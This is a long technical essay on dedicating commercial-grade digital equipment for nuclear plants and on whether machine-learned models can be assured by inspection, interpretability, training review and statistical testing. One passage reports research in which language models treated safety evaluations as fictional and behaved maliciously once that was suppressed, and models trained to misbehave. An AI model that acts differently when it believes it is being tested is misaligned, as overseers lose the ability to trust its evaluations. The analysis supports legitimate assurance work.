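In the simplest example, a utility replaces an analogue meter in a control room with a digital one. The meter shows operators the value of a single variable, and a second meter provides a redundant reading. The digital meter contains a microprocessor but has only one function, and users cannot reprogram it. A technician changes the display's range by changing the faceplate and an internal switch.

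Thousands of these indicators have worked for several years in other industries, including pharmaceuticals and chemicals. The current model has been in use for only about a year, but it is the third in a series of nearly identical digital meters, and the latest redesign changed only the faceplate, so experience with the older models is relevant. The utility also contacts selected users to confirm that they run the meter continuously, in similar conditions, and have had no trouble with silent failures, in which a wrong reading looks normal.

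The utility buys three meters and tests the accuracy, range and response time of each. An outside laboratory tests one or a few from the batch for resistance to earthquakes, heat and electromagnetic interference. The utility then tries to make the meters fail by sweeping the input slowly and quickly through its whole range, holding it steady, adding electrical noise, lowering the supply voltage and feeding in signals that are too large or too small.

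The utility accepts the meter on this evidence, without a survey or a detailed review of the internal design. It gives no formal credit for the supplier's development process, although it would normally ask the supplier how the device works and where else customers use it. The supplier also agrees to report any errors it finds later.

The two meters contain the same software, so one fault could make both show the same wrong value, and their agreement would reassure the operators. Testing and history make this unlikely but do not rule it out, so the utility also relies on periodic calibration and on other instruments that let operators read or infer the same variable. The meters do not start or stop any equipment, so a person has a chance to notice the discrepancy before anything happens.

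### The same meter with a pump attached

In the next example, a meter from the same supplier and product line shows the water level in a sump, a pit that collects water in the reactor building. This version also has an electrical contact that closes when the water reaches a set level, starting a pump that moves the water to radioactive waste tanks. If the contact fails to close, the sump could overflow and spill radioactive water.

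The utility now decides that tests and operating history are not enough, so it sends a team to survey the supplier. The team includes people who understand digital systems, measurement and control, software quality and manufacturing. They compare the supplier's quality manual with its actual practices, review its testing and examine the software's architecture. They look especially for internal faults that could affect the contact, and check which of them the meter's diagnostics would detect.

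The contact also adds critical characteristics. The utility checks that technicians can adjust the level at which it closes, that it responds quickly enough, and that it has suitable hysteresis. Hysteresis is a gap between the levels at which a switch turns on and off, which prevents ripples on the water from switching the pump repeatedly.

The standard for the supplier is still modest. The utility wants evidence that the quality programme governed at least the manufacture of the hardware, so the supplier may have written the software before the programme existed. The utility may also use an earlier survey, even another utility's, if it covers the same characteristics and the important failure modes.

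The product is nearly the same in the two examples. The added contact is simple, and many other customers already use it. But the device now acts without waiting for a person, and a failure has safety and economic consequences, so the utility wants to know more about how it works inside.

### A ventilation controller that the utility configures

In the third example, a digital controller replaces an old pneumatic system that ventilates and cools a room of electrical switchgear. The switchgear is safety-related, so the controller is too. In winter it adjusts dampers to mix cold outside air with the air in the room. In summer it holds the outside damper at 10% open and switches an air-conditioning compressor on and off. It must use the outside temperature to choose between these modes.

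This is a general-purpose product. The supplier stores a library of function blocks in the product's permanent memory, and each customer connects the blocks to build a control program. The utility therefore develops the configuration for its own room under its Appendix B programme and dedicates the built-in firmware, which the supplier wrote.

The survey takes several days on site, and the utility pays the supplier for its help. The team reads files, interviews key staff and carries out a thread audit, in which reviewers follow one requirement through the design, the code and the tests, checking at each stage that the documents match. The team also reads samples of the source code and studies how the software schedules its tasks. Some documents are missing or incomplete, and the supplier corrects them before delivery.

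The supplier's records show about 1,500 units in the field and no reported software-related deficiency over the controller's life. The example doesn't give the total running time needed to calculate a failure rate. The survey finds a strong system for collecting user reports, and discussions with the supplier and selected users establish that many other installations rely on the same standard function blocks.

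The utility tests the controller with its own configuration loaded. Some tests check each requirement in the software specification, and others cut the power or remove an input to see whether the controller moves to a safe state. Challenge tests combine several disturbances, such as sudden changes on more than one input and mistakes at the keypad.

The engineers also program a symbol to flash on the front panel whenever the control program is running. An operator who visits the room periodically can see from this "heartbeat" whether the program has stopped. A running program can still control the temperature incorrectly, but independent alarms warn of a wrong temperature, and the operators have time to restore cooling by hand.

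The utility concludes that the supplier's process is adequate, although it does not fully comply with Appendix B. It can do so because Part 21 does not require the supplier to have followed Appendix B. The survey, tests and operating history together must give equivalent assurance.

### How far to open the box

Dedication requires more white-box evidence when the product is more complex or its failure would be more serious, as the dependability characteristics in the three examples show.

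| Characteristic | Plain meter | Meter with pump contact | Ventilation controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of design and manufacture | Inspection, tests and operating history | Survey of practices and software architecture, with operating history | A fuller survey, including a thread audit and code samples, with operating history |
| Failure modes | Failure analysis and challenge tests | Review of internal faults and diagnostics as well | The same review, with more demanding tests, a heartbeat and independent alarms |
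| Control of versions | Record of the firmware number on arrival | Review during the survey | Review and audit of plans, baselines and changes |
| Problem reporting | Agreement with the supplier | Review of the supplier's procedures | Review of the supplier's procedures |
| Reliability | Operating history | Supplier's tests or analysis, with operating history | Supplier's tests or analysis, with operating history |

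External testing reveals less about a complex device than about a simple one. The plain meter has one input and one function, and a few outward failure modes cover every internal fault, according to the failure analysis. A tester can explore most of what it does. The controller has modes, settings and combinations of function blocks, so the same number of tests covers a much smaller share of its possible behaviour. Knowing the design helps the dedicator decide which tests matter.

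Even a simple product needs stronger evidence when its failure would have more serious consequences. The pump contact therefore requires a survey, although the meter is otherwise almost the same. In another EPRI example, programmable controllers that start emergency cooling systems require a still deeper examination.

In the guideline's opening summary, EPRI warns that problems with digital equipment most often arise because people treat the devices as "black boxes". They don't understand a device well enough, and it behaves in unexpected and unwanted ways. To prevent this, EPRI says utilities should know enough about how a device works to anticipate the types of failure and abnormal conditions that could arise.

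This warning holds even for the plain meter, which the utility accepts largely on black-box evidence. The utility also knows some facts about the inside of the meter, namely that it has one function, that no user can reprogram it, and that changing the range does not change the software. Without these facts, the utility could not tell whether its tests were thorough or whether experience from a chemical plant was relevant. The same tests would prove much less about a device that looked equally simple from outside but contained a general-purpose computer with dozens of hidden modes.

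EPRI gives examples but does not specify how many functions make a survey necessary or how many lines of code a reviewer should read. A dedicator under commercial pressure could therefore stop too early and describe the decision as engineering judgement. A regulator can use the required records to challenge that decision.

A dedication also applies only to the use that the dedicator examined. To move the plain meter to another system, the utility would have to compare the new requirements with the old ones and revisit the failure analysis. It would also have to consider whether using the same device in several places would weaken the plant's protection against common-cause failure.

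### What the NRC accepts now

The current NRC guidance on dedication is Regulatory Guide 1.164, which describes methods NRC staff consider acceptable. The notice *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) announced Revision 1, dated April 2024. The original guide, issued in June 2017, endorsed in part an EPRI guideline that revised NP-5652, so the procedure from the 1980s still underlies modern practice. The NRC has also endorsed, with clarifications, industry guidance on using SIL certificates to support the dedication of digital equipment.

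Wider changes began in May 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale. Part 53, a new framework for licensing reactors, lets developers build equipment to commercial standards if it is not safety-related and needs no special treatment, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). This does not apply to the safety-related items for which a plant would need dedication.

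The rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026 could affect dedication more directly. It would create Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B that would draw on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for companies in the nuclear supply chain. Commenters had complained that Appendix B was inflexible, out of line with international standards and unfamiliar to many suppliers outside the nuclear industry. Appendix B also reflects the technology of the 1970s and does not explicitly address digital systems or software quality.

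An applicant could use Appendix T only for a plant of the same design as one already built and operated. The new plant could differ from the earlier one, but not in how its equipment is classified, designed or made. The applicant would need procedures for choosing suppliers, checking that they continue to provide acceptable products, and inspecting and testing what arrives. Software that performs a safety function would need documentation and control throughout its life.

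The NRC suggests that it may no longer need to oversee the suppliers to such plants, because it would already have checked the designs and manufacturing methods at the first plant. This is reasonable when the equipment is the same. Without that oversight, the plant's owner would have more responsibility for noticing when a supplier changed something, and software changes are easy to miss.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the agency independently, broadly supported the idea in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). It found that Appendix T could adequately replace Appendix B for these later plants, and suggested considering Appendix T for first plants too, since suppliers might otherwise need two quality programmes for the same design. But it found a gap in the software requirements for digital control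 systems. The draft covered safety functions only under design-basis conditions, the events that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle, so it would miss some digital equipment that is not safety-related but still provides important backup protection.

Public comments on the proposed Appendix T closed on 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) in the trade magazine Nuclear News. A schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) listed the final rule for 23 November 2026. It had listed the proposal for February, but the proposal appeared about five months later, so the final rule may also be late.

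The proposal does not list Part 21 among the regulations it would amend. If the definition of dedication still refers to Appendix B, a plant could run its own quality programme under Appendix T, but its commercial-grade items would still have to be equivalent to products made under Appendix B. A separate proposal on microreactors does affect Part 21, according to the Health Physics Society's list *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026).

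## Does a learned model have a design that anyone could inspect?

A commercial-grade survey works only if the supplier has a design to show. At the ventilation controller's supplier, reviewers read samples of code and followed a requirement from the specification to the tests. The supplier of a learned model could also show reviewers a lot of material, but much less of it would explain why the product behaves as it does.

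Developers build a learned model by choosing an architecture, which fixes how the calculations are arranged, and collecting examples of the behaviour they want. A training program, also written by people, then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, until its outputs match the examples well enough, so nobody writes the weights themselves. An ordinary image classifier may have millions of weights, and a large language model, which generates text, may have many billions.

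### Built-in quality, one attribute at a time

EPRI's 1996 guideline gives examples of what a dedicator can examine when judging built-in quality, and several apply to learned models with little change. A supplier can document its staff's experience, quality assurance, testing and version control, and it can number a file of weights like any other file. The attributes that concern the design itself are harder to apply to learned models.

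| Attribute | What a model's developer could show | What the developer generally could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A short, regular architecture | A simple account of what the weights do together |
| Deterministic control flow and data flow | The order of the calculations | How to predict the output without running the model |
| Traceability from requirements to code and tests | The requirements, the data chosen to meet them and the test results | Which part of the model meets each requirement |
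| Unneeded features and their effects | The intended uses, and tests for some unwanted behaviour | A complete list of what the model can do |
| Design reviews | Reviews of the architecture, training program and data | A review of the weights comparable to reading code |
| Predictable failure modes | The kinds of wrong output seen in tests | Which other inputs will cause them |

Reviewers normally study a program's control flow to work out what it will do, but this can fail for a learned model even when its control flow is simpler than an ordinary program's. A typical image classifier performs the same additions and multiplications in the same order for every image, while a controller's program may branch in thousands of places. Yet a reviewer can know every step the classifier will take and still be unable to say whether it will label a particular image as diseased.

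Unneeded features are a problem in a learned model because they rarely occupy a separate part of it. An unused mode in a controller usually corresponds to identifiable code, which the supplier can disable or an analyst can examine. A language model bought to summarise medical notes can probably also write poetry and computer programs, but its developer did not add these abilities one by one and usually cannot remove one without risking changes to others.

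The missing trace from requirement to code is the most serious gap. Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that detects small haemorrhages in photographs of the retina. The developer can show an auditor the requirement, the labelled photographs of haemorrhages used in training, and a good score on a separate set of photographs. For a conventional program, the auditor would also read the code that detects haemorrhages and check it against the requirement. In place of that code, the classifier has a file of numbers, and the auditor cannot find the part that detects haemorrhages.

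This matters because a model can pass a test for the wrong reason. If most of the photographs showing disease came from one clinic, whose camera leaves a faint mark in the corner, the classifier may have learned to recognise the mark. In a conventional program, a reviewer could notice code that examines the corner of the image. With the classifier, someone has to suspect the problem and devise a test for it.

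Even a more cooperative supplier could not provide a design explanation linking the requirement to the weights, because nobody ever produced one. As with other components, the supplier may also withhold some records, such as the training data, and may not have kept others, such as the labelling instructions.

### What analysts can recover from ordinary code

Ordinary SOUP often lacks design documents too, so the comparison is fair only if analysts can learn something useful from its code. Two analyses of industrial control software show that they can.

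In 2003, Bishop and colleagues examined a product that had been used in control and protection systems for over ten years. It contained more than 100,000 lines of C and 20,000 lines of assembler. Some of the C had been translated automatically from another language. No usable formal specification was available, and experts on the product were scarce.

The team therefore looked for faults that would be wrong in any program, so it did not need to know what this one was meant to do. It searched for unsafe uses of the language, such as reading a variable before giving it a value, and for hidden ways that one part of the program could disturb another, such as writing to memory that belonged to a different task.

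The tools produced about 100 findings per thousand lines of code. After inspecting them, the analysts reported about ten per thousand lines to the product's experts, who accepted about one of those ten as a genuine issue. Of the accepted issues, 70% were minor breaches of good practice, 13% could have become faults during later maintenance, and 17% were minor safety issues that needed code changes. The work took about three person-days per thousand lines.

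This static analysis produced over half of the findings in the product's qualification programme but none of the major or critical safety faults. Field experience had revealed most of those faults, and the supplier had corrected them before the analysis began. They tended to involve timing, communication between devices, or software that no longer matched its hardware, which the analysis was not designed to find. It mainly provided confidence that the less critical parts of the program would not corrupt the more critical ones.

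Stroud (2026), in *Experience with static analysis*, describes similar work on software in systems already certified to a high level of safety integrity. His case study is a mature, widely used set of input and output modules for industrial plants, whose software engineers had reverse-engineered from assembler into C. An analysis tool produced 2,462 findings, which the analysts reduced to 95, then to 13 distinct issues, and then to eight significant ones, or about 0.07 per thousand lines. This rate covers only the kinds of defect that the tool was set to detect.

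One of Stroud's examples is a timer that copies a 32-bit clock in two halves. Very occasionally, the clock's lower half returns to zero between the two copies. The program then combines the old lower half with the new upper half and records a start time that is wrong by about 65 seconds. This can happen only during a 100-nanosecond window every 65.5 seconds. If the program reads the clock once a second, the error will occur about once in 20 years. A plant with 60 of these devices could expect it every four months.

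A tester would probably miss this fault, but an analyst with the code can find the line responsible, state exactly what triggers the error, calculate how often it will happen and propose a correction. The analyst doesn't need the original design documents, although Stroud notes that interpreting findings about third-party code requires the supplier's help.

In some cases, analysts can go further and prove that a program contains no faults of a particular kind. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues) calls this technique indispensable for safety-critical embedded systems.

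An integrator can use all these methods on the conventional software that loads and runs a learned model. This is worth doing because a memory error there could corrupt any answer. But these methods would not reveal whether the weights produce good answers. A weight that leads to a missed haemorrhage breaks no rule of the programming language, and it may be essential for classifying other images correctly.

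Some properties of a model are precise enough to prove. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* is a tutorial on applying static analysis to machine-learned models, and its main example is a neural network that estimates the distance an aircraft needs to stop. An engineer might want to prove that the estimate never decreases when only the aircraft's weight increases. The engineer can write this requirement as mathematics because braking distance is a single number with a physical meaning, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for the requirement that a medical summary omit nothing important.

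### What interpretability research can see

Interpretability researchers examine a trained model's internal calculations to try to work out how it produces its outputs. A probe tests whether the model's internal activity contains information about a concept the researcher has chosen, though the model may not use that information. Other methods break the activity into simpler components, trace how these components influence one another, or describe the activity in ordinary language.

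Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a small change to this list at one layer affects the list at the final layer, where the model selects its next word. They averaged the effect over many positions in 1,000 text samples:

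J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in chosen layer)

The result is a matrix for each layer. Multiplying it by the layer's current numbers and then scoring words with the model's usual method gives a ranked list of words that the internal state makes the model more likely to use, immediately or later in the text.

The lists often contain words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects three invited responses from outside experts. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. To answer "Paris", a model can first identify France. Gurnee and colleagues found that replacing such an intermediate concept with another could change the final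 answer, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Nanda reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public.

This is white-box evidence, and it recovers a small part of the missing explanation. But another experiment in the paper shows that the lens gives only a partial view. When the researchers replaced the internal concept "Spanish" with "French", the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish. The model must have been using information about the language in at least two ways, and the intervention changed only one of them.

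Gurnee and colleagues report other limits. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its word lists do not show how the concepts relate to one another. Some lists make no sense to human readers, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens. The lists are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Well-practised calculations may bypass the part of the model that the lens reads, and the researchers cannot predict which tasks this will affect.

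### Using such findings in an acceptance case

Interpretability findings could help with failure analysis. If they suggested that the retinal classifier was responding to the mark in the corner of the photograph, the integrator could cover the mark and see whether the results changed. Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for generating hypotheses of this kind. He also expects it to miss important things and produce many false alarms, and says almost all existing interpretability techniques would do the same.

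The findings could also give an assessor good reason to put less weight on a model's ordinary test results. During some safety evaluations, the J-lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as artificial. Suppressing these representations sometimes led to malicious behaviour that had not appeared before.

A clean result would be much less useful. In two models trained to misbehave, the lens did reveal signs of the problem, such as the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. However, the researchers knew that these models had a fault. An assessor who found no suspicious words in a new product would not know whether the model was safe or the lens had missed something. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring with the lens would be sufficient, because a harmful behaviour could become automatic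 and leave no trace in the lists.

Every static analysis tool that Bishop and colleagues used also missed some of the faults it was supposed to detect. But those faults had clear definitions, so analysts could compare tools and check the results by hand. Dedication requires an acceptance criterion for each critical characteristic, and it is hard to see what the criterion for a J-lens examination would be. A criterion such as "no worrying words appear" would reject some good models and accept some bad ones, at unknown rates.

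The integrator also needs access to the weights. If the supplier provides a model only through an online service, the supplier must examine the model itself or let someone else do so. For now, interpretability seems best suited to a supporting role, in which it can reveal a reason to reject or restrict a model but cannot justify accepting one. Gurnee and colleagues think that further work could allow greater reliance on their method.

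### Assuring the training or the surrounding system

One alternative is to treat the data and training process as the design, as does AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. People choose the data and training method for reasons that a reviewer can examine. For the retinal classifier, the reviewer could ask which clinics supplied the photographs, how specialists labelled them, and whether the developer kept the test and training photographs separate. These questions might well uncover the problem with the camera mark.

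York's wider guidance takes a similar approach. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) summarises its headings, which cover identifying hazards, defining safety requirements, implementing them with machine learning and verifying the learned model. They also cover managing "assurance deficits", or gaps in the evidence, so developers are expected to address those gaps.

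Safety standards already rely heavily on process for conventional software, so reviewing how a model was trained is not a lower standard in principle. But programmers produce code that someone else can check against the requirement, whereas training produces weights, and good data does not guarantee that the model learned what was intended. Reviewing the training also becomes harder as the data grows. Reviewers can examine the sources of 50,000 retinal photographs, but they can only sample the text used to train a large language model.

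Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote HSE's SOUP reports, and John Rushby prefer to place little trust in the model. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they argue that developers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They compare the problem with the use of SOUP and commercial software, and they recommend surrounding the learned parts with other systems that guard against their failures. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they apply the argument beyond language models, to autonomous vehicles, where a learned perception system builds the picture of the world on which every later decision depends.

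In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call learned components "untrusted black boxes" and say that attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance. They think training a language model to suppress harmful outputs will always be imperfect, because the model has huge numbers of defects that are individually rare.

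Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with traditional software, which engineers can assure "because we know exactly how it works". That overstates what engineers know. The modules in Stroud's case study had been in wide use for years, yet his team found eight significant issues that others had missed. But engineers can usually find out how a particular piece of code works when they need to. Nobody can yet do the same reliably for a large model, and this difference is enough to support Bloomfield and Rushby's main point.

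Bloomfield and Rushby's approach depends on having something more trustworthy than the learned model to rely on. They acknowledge that a system for checking what a vehicle's cameras see may itself need machine learning, and the integrator must then justify that model as well. The York approach is more useful in such cases, because some learned component has to do the job and careful review of its training is better than none. Where a simple independent check is available, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach gives the stronger argument, because the integrator can examine the check in full.

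### Writing critical characteristics for a model

All of these approaches require someone to state what the model must do. Under dedication, that statement is a list of critical characteristics, and an integrator could write a plausible one for the retinal classifier. The figures and details below are invented.

| Type of characteristic | Retinal classifier | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
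| Identity | The weights and supporting software match the approved versions | The same, if the supplier discloses them |
| Required function | Detects at least 90% of cases that need a specialist | Gives correct and helpful answers |
| Operating conditions | Adults with diabetes, photographed with two named cameras | Any question that a user might type |
| Must not do | Must not give a result for a photograph too blurred to assess | Must not give harmful advice |
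| Built-in quality | Records show where the photographs came from and who labelled them | Records cover the main sources of a vast body of text |

The classifier's entries are specific enough for two assessors to agree on how to check them. However, specialists sometimes disagree about a photograph, so the integrator must decide whose judgement counts as correct. A classifier could also detect 90% of cases overall while missing half of those in a small group of patients, so the list may need a separate figure for each group. Medical researchers face both of these difficult problems with any diagnostic test.

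The classifier also has few outward failure modes. It can miss a disease, report one that is not there, or fail to give an answer. As with the digital meter in EPRI's example, engineers can trace the effect of each failure on the patient without knowing its internal cause. They can therefore prepare for each kind of failure, even though they cannot predict which photographs will cause one.

An assessor could not verify the language model's entries, although they look like requirements. "Correct and helpful" has no agreed meaning across every possible question, and a wrong answer can take any form that text can. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise observe that correctness is hard to specify or check for general-purpose systems. They add that some of the danger comes from the model doing exactly what a user asks, such as helping to plan an attack. A failure analysis that starts from malfunctions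 would not find that hazard.

An integrator can make progress by specifying the model's use instead of the model itself. IEC 62304 and nuclear dedication already take this approach. Suppose a hospital wants the language model only to turn a doctor's discharge notes into a letter for the patient. The integrator could require that the letter list every medicine in the notes, with the same dose, and mention no others. A conventional program could check much of this by comparing both texts with a list of drugs.

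Even this narrower task has requirements that are hard to turn into precise criteria. The letter should not bury an urgent warning under routine advice, and a worried patient should be able to understand it. Doctors could score a sample of letters on both points, and the integrator could set a minimum score, but the result would depend on which doctors and notes the integrator chose. The model would also keep all its other abilities, and unexpected text in the notes, such as an instruction pasted in from an email, might trigger one of them.

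## How much can testing and operating history prove?

An integrator that cannot examine how a component works can usually still run it, whether the component is a compiled program without source code or a learned model with billions of weights. The integrator can also ask how the component has performed for other users. Statisticians have worked out how much reliability tests and operating history can demonstrate, and under what conditions.

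### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose an integrator wants to show that a shutdown function fails less than once in 1,000 demands. It runs n realistic tests, and the function passes them all. If the true probability of failure per demand is p, the chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The integrator needs enough tests to make luck a poor explanation for the clean result. For a confidence level C, it sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

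n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and C = 0.99, this is −4.605 divided by −0.0010005, or 4,603 tests after rounding up.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

For small p, the number of tests is close to 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Claiming a p ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many tests. At one test a minute, 4,603 tests take a little over three days and 46,050 take about a month, so both are practical for many products. The developers of DUST-EXPERT used statistical tests to support a target of one failure in 1,000.

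A confidence level of 99% means that a component with a failure probability of p would pass all the tests only 1% of the time. It does not mean that the component has a 99% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests.

The formula applies only if no test fails. An integrator that decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 6,600 tests instead of 4,603. If the supplier fixes the fault, the count starts again, because the repaired program is a different program. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in that time and has each fault repaired. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect more failures from the second.

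### The conditions behind the formula

The tests must resemble real use. Engineers describe real use with an operational profile, which gives the relative frequency of each input the component will receive, and testers choose inputs at random according to that profile. Many ordinary tests do not count towards n because their inputs are not chosen this way. A tester who deliberately tries extreme values may find more faults, but the failure rate on those values is not the failure rate in service.

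Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the profile in the tests or past use must be identical to the future one. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The supplier's records show no use of this mode, because nobody considers maintenance part of normal operation. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will stop doing its job, even though the two profiles differ at only one point.

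The component may also depend on something nobody thought to include in the profile. In another of their examples, a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that its software did not use them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Each test must also be independent of the ones before it, which is a problem for software that keeps data from one test to the next. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that would pass its first 65,535 tests and fail the next, when its counter returns to zero and causes a wrong output. Ladkin and Littlewood address retained data by restricting or redefining the trial. Many reactor protection systems return to the same starting state after each demand, so earlier demands cannot affect later ones. For a function that detects rapid rises in temperature, the whole sequence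 of readings since the last reset can count as a single input.

Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures could produce dangerously optimistic claims.

Finally, the tester needs an oracle, a person or program that decides whether each output is correct. If the oracle misses half of all failures, 4,603 tests with no detected failures support a claim no stronger than one failure in 500. Ladkin and Littlewood require the oracle to detect every failure, including any that another fault hides.

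Daniels and Tudor think these conditions hold so rarely that engineers should not trust many software reliability models. They note that DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, does not let developers derive a failure rate from the software's assurance level. Their examples are good warnings, but most show a broken condition rather than an error in the mathematics. The program with the counter, for instance, would not qualify under Ladkin and Littlewood's rules unless it reset between demands. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that each condition holds before looking at the number of tests.

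### Where testing runs out

Testing is an impractical way to demonstrate the reliability that aircraft flight control needs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

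Testing is more practical for a system that receives few inputs, as long as testers can run those inputs quickly. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, if the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. This helps explain why testing suits an emergency shutdown function better than a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs every second. Butler and Finelli caution that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers also takes time.

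Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. They model an observer who starts with no useful beliefs about a program and then sees it run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it survives for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours of perfect operation, the observer should therefore expect an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure. To expect an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run perfectly for a billion hours.

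Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

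The 1998 study group that Littlewood chaired concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that safety cases should therefore not depend on more than that. If a plant needs a failure probability of one in a million, its designers should not rely on one program to achieve it.

### Starting from a belief about the component

An assessor usually has some expectation about a component's failure rate before testing begins. For example, a source-code analysis or a good development process may give reason to expect a low rate. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this expectation as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive.

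A complete prior is hard to justify because nobody can say exactly how likely each possible failure rate is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a few statements about the prior. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the method then uses the prior that least supports the reliability claim among all those that fit the statements.

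For example, suppose the assessor is 90% sure before testing that the component fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, and wants to be 99% sure that it fails no more than once in 1,000. In the worst case, the good components are as bad as that first belief allows, at one failure in 10,000, and the rest are only just unacceptable, so that tests have the most trouble exposing them. After n passes, the assessor's confidence is

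0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 99% after about 2,700 tests. An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need about 5,100, which is more than the simple formula requires.

White-box evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, provided the assessor's belief has a sound basis. A supplier's good record may provide less support than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and the observer has no other information, the expected probability of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore give only 90%, even if all the projects were comparable.

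*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will operate without failure, but the result depends on the assessor's initial statements and on the model of how failures occur. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that even intensive and expensive analyses of how improbable accidents are have often been wrong.

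### A bound for software in wide use

The failure-free formula is of little help with a commercial product that has failed in the field and been repaired. For this situation, Bishop and Bloomfield developed a bound on the mean time to failure (MTTF), which Bishop and colleagues used in their work on SOUP:

MTTF ≥ e·t / (N·d)

Here t is the total time users have run the software, N is the number of faults it contained at release, d is the number of times each fault causes a failure before the supplier fixes it, and e is about 2.718.

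The constant comes from the largest failure rate that one fault can be expected to contribute after a time t. By then, a fault that causes frequent failures has probably appeared and the supplier has removed it, while one that almost never causes failures probably remains but contributes little. If a fault causes failures at a rate λ, the chance that it has not yet appeared is e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is greatest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(e·t). With N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore no more than N/(e·t), and the reciprocal gives the bound for immediate repair. Slow repair raises each fault's contribution, which is why d appears in the denominator.

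Suppose 1,000 units have run continuously for two years, giving t = 2,000 years, and the software began with ten faults.

| Situation | Calculation | MTTF of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier fixes each fault after its first failure | 2.718 × 2,000 / (10 × 1) | At least about 540 years |
| Each fault causes five failures before repair | 2.718 × 2,000 / (10 × 5) | At least about 110 years |
| A new release adds four faults and has one month of use | 2.718 × 83.3 / (4 × 1) | About 57 years, counting only the new faults |

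If every failure were dangerous, the first figure would fall within the hourly range for SIL 2 and the other two within the range for SIL 1. Even if the true MTTF were at the 540-year bound, a user somewhere in the fleet would see a failure every six or seven months.

The new release loses most of the benefit of two years' use because its new faults have had only one month to appear. Including the old faults lowers the bound further, to about 51 years. The fleet would need nearly ten months of use before the bound could return to 540 years, even counting only the four new faults. Bishop and colleagues conclude that if a product keeps gaining new functions, its reliability may show no overall growth and may even decline.

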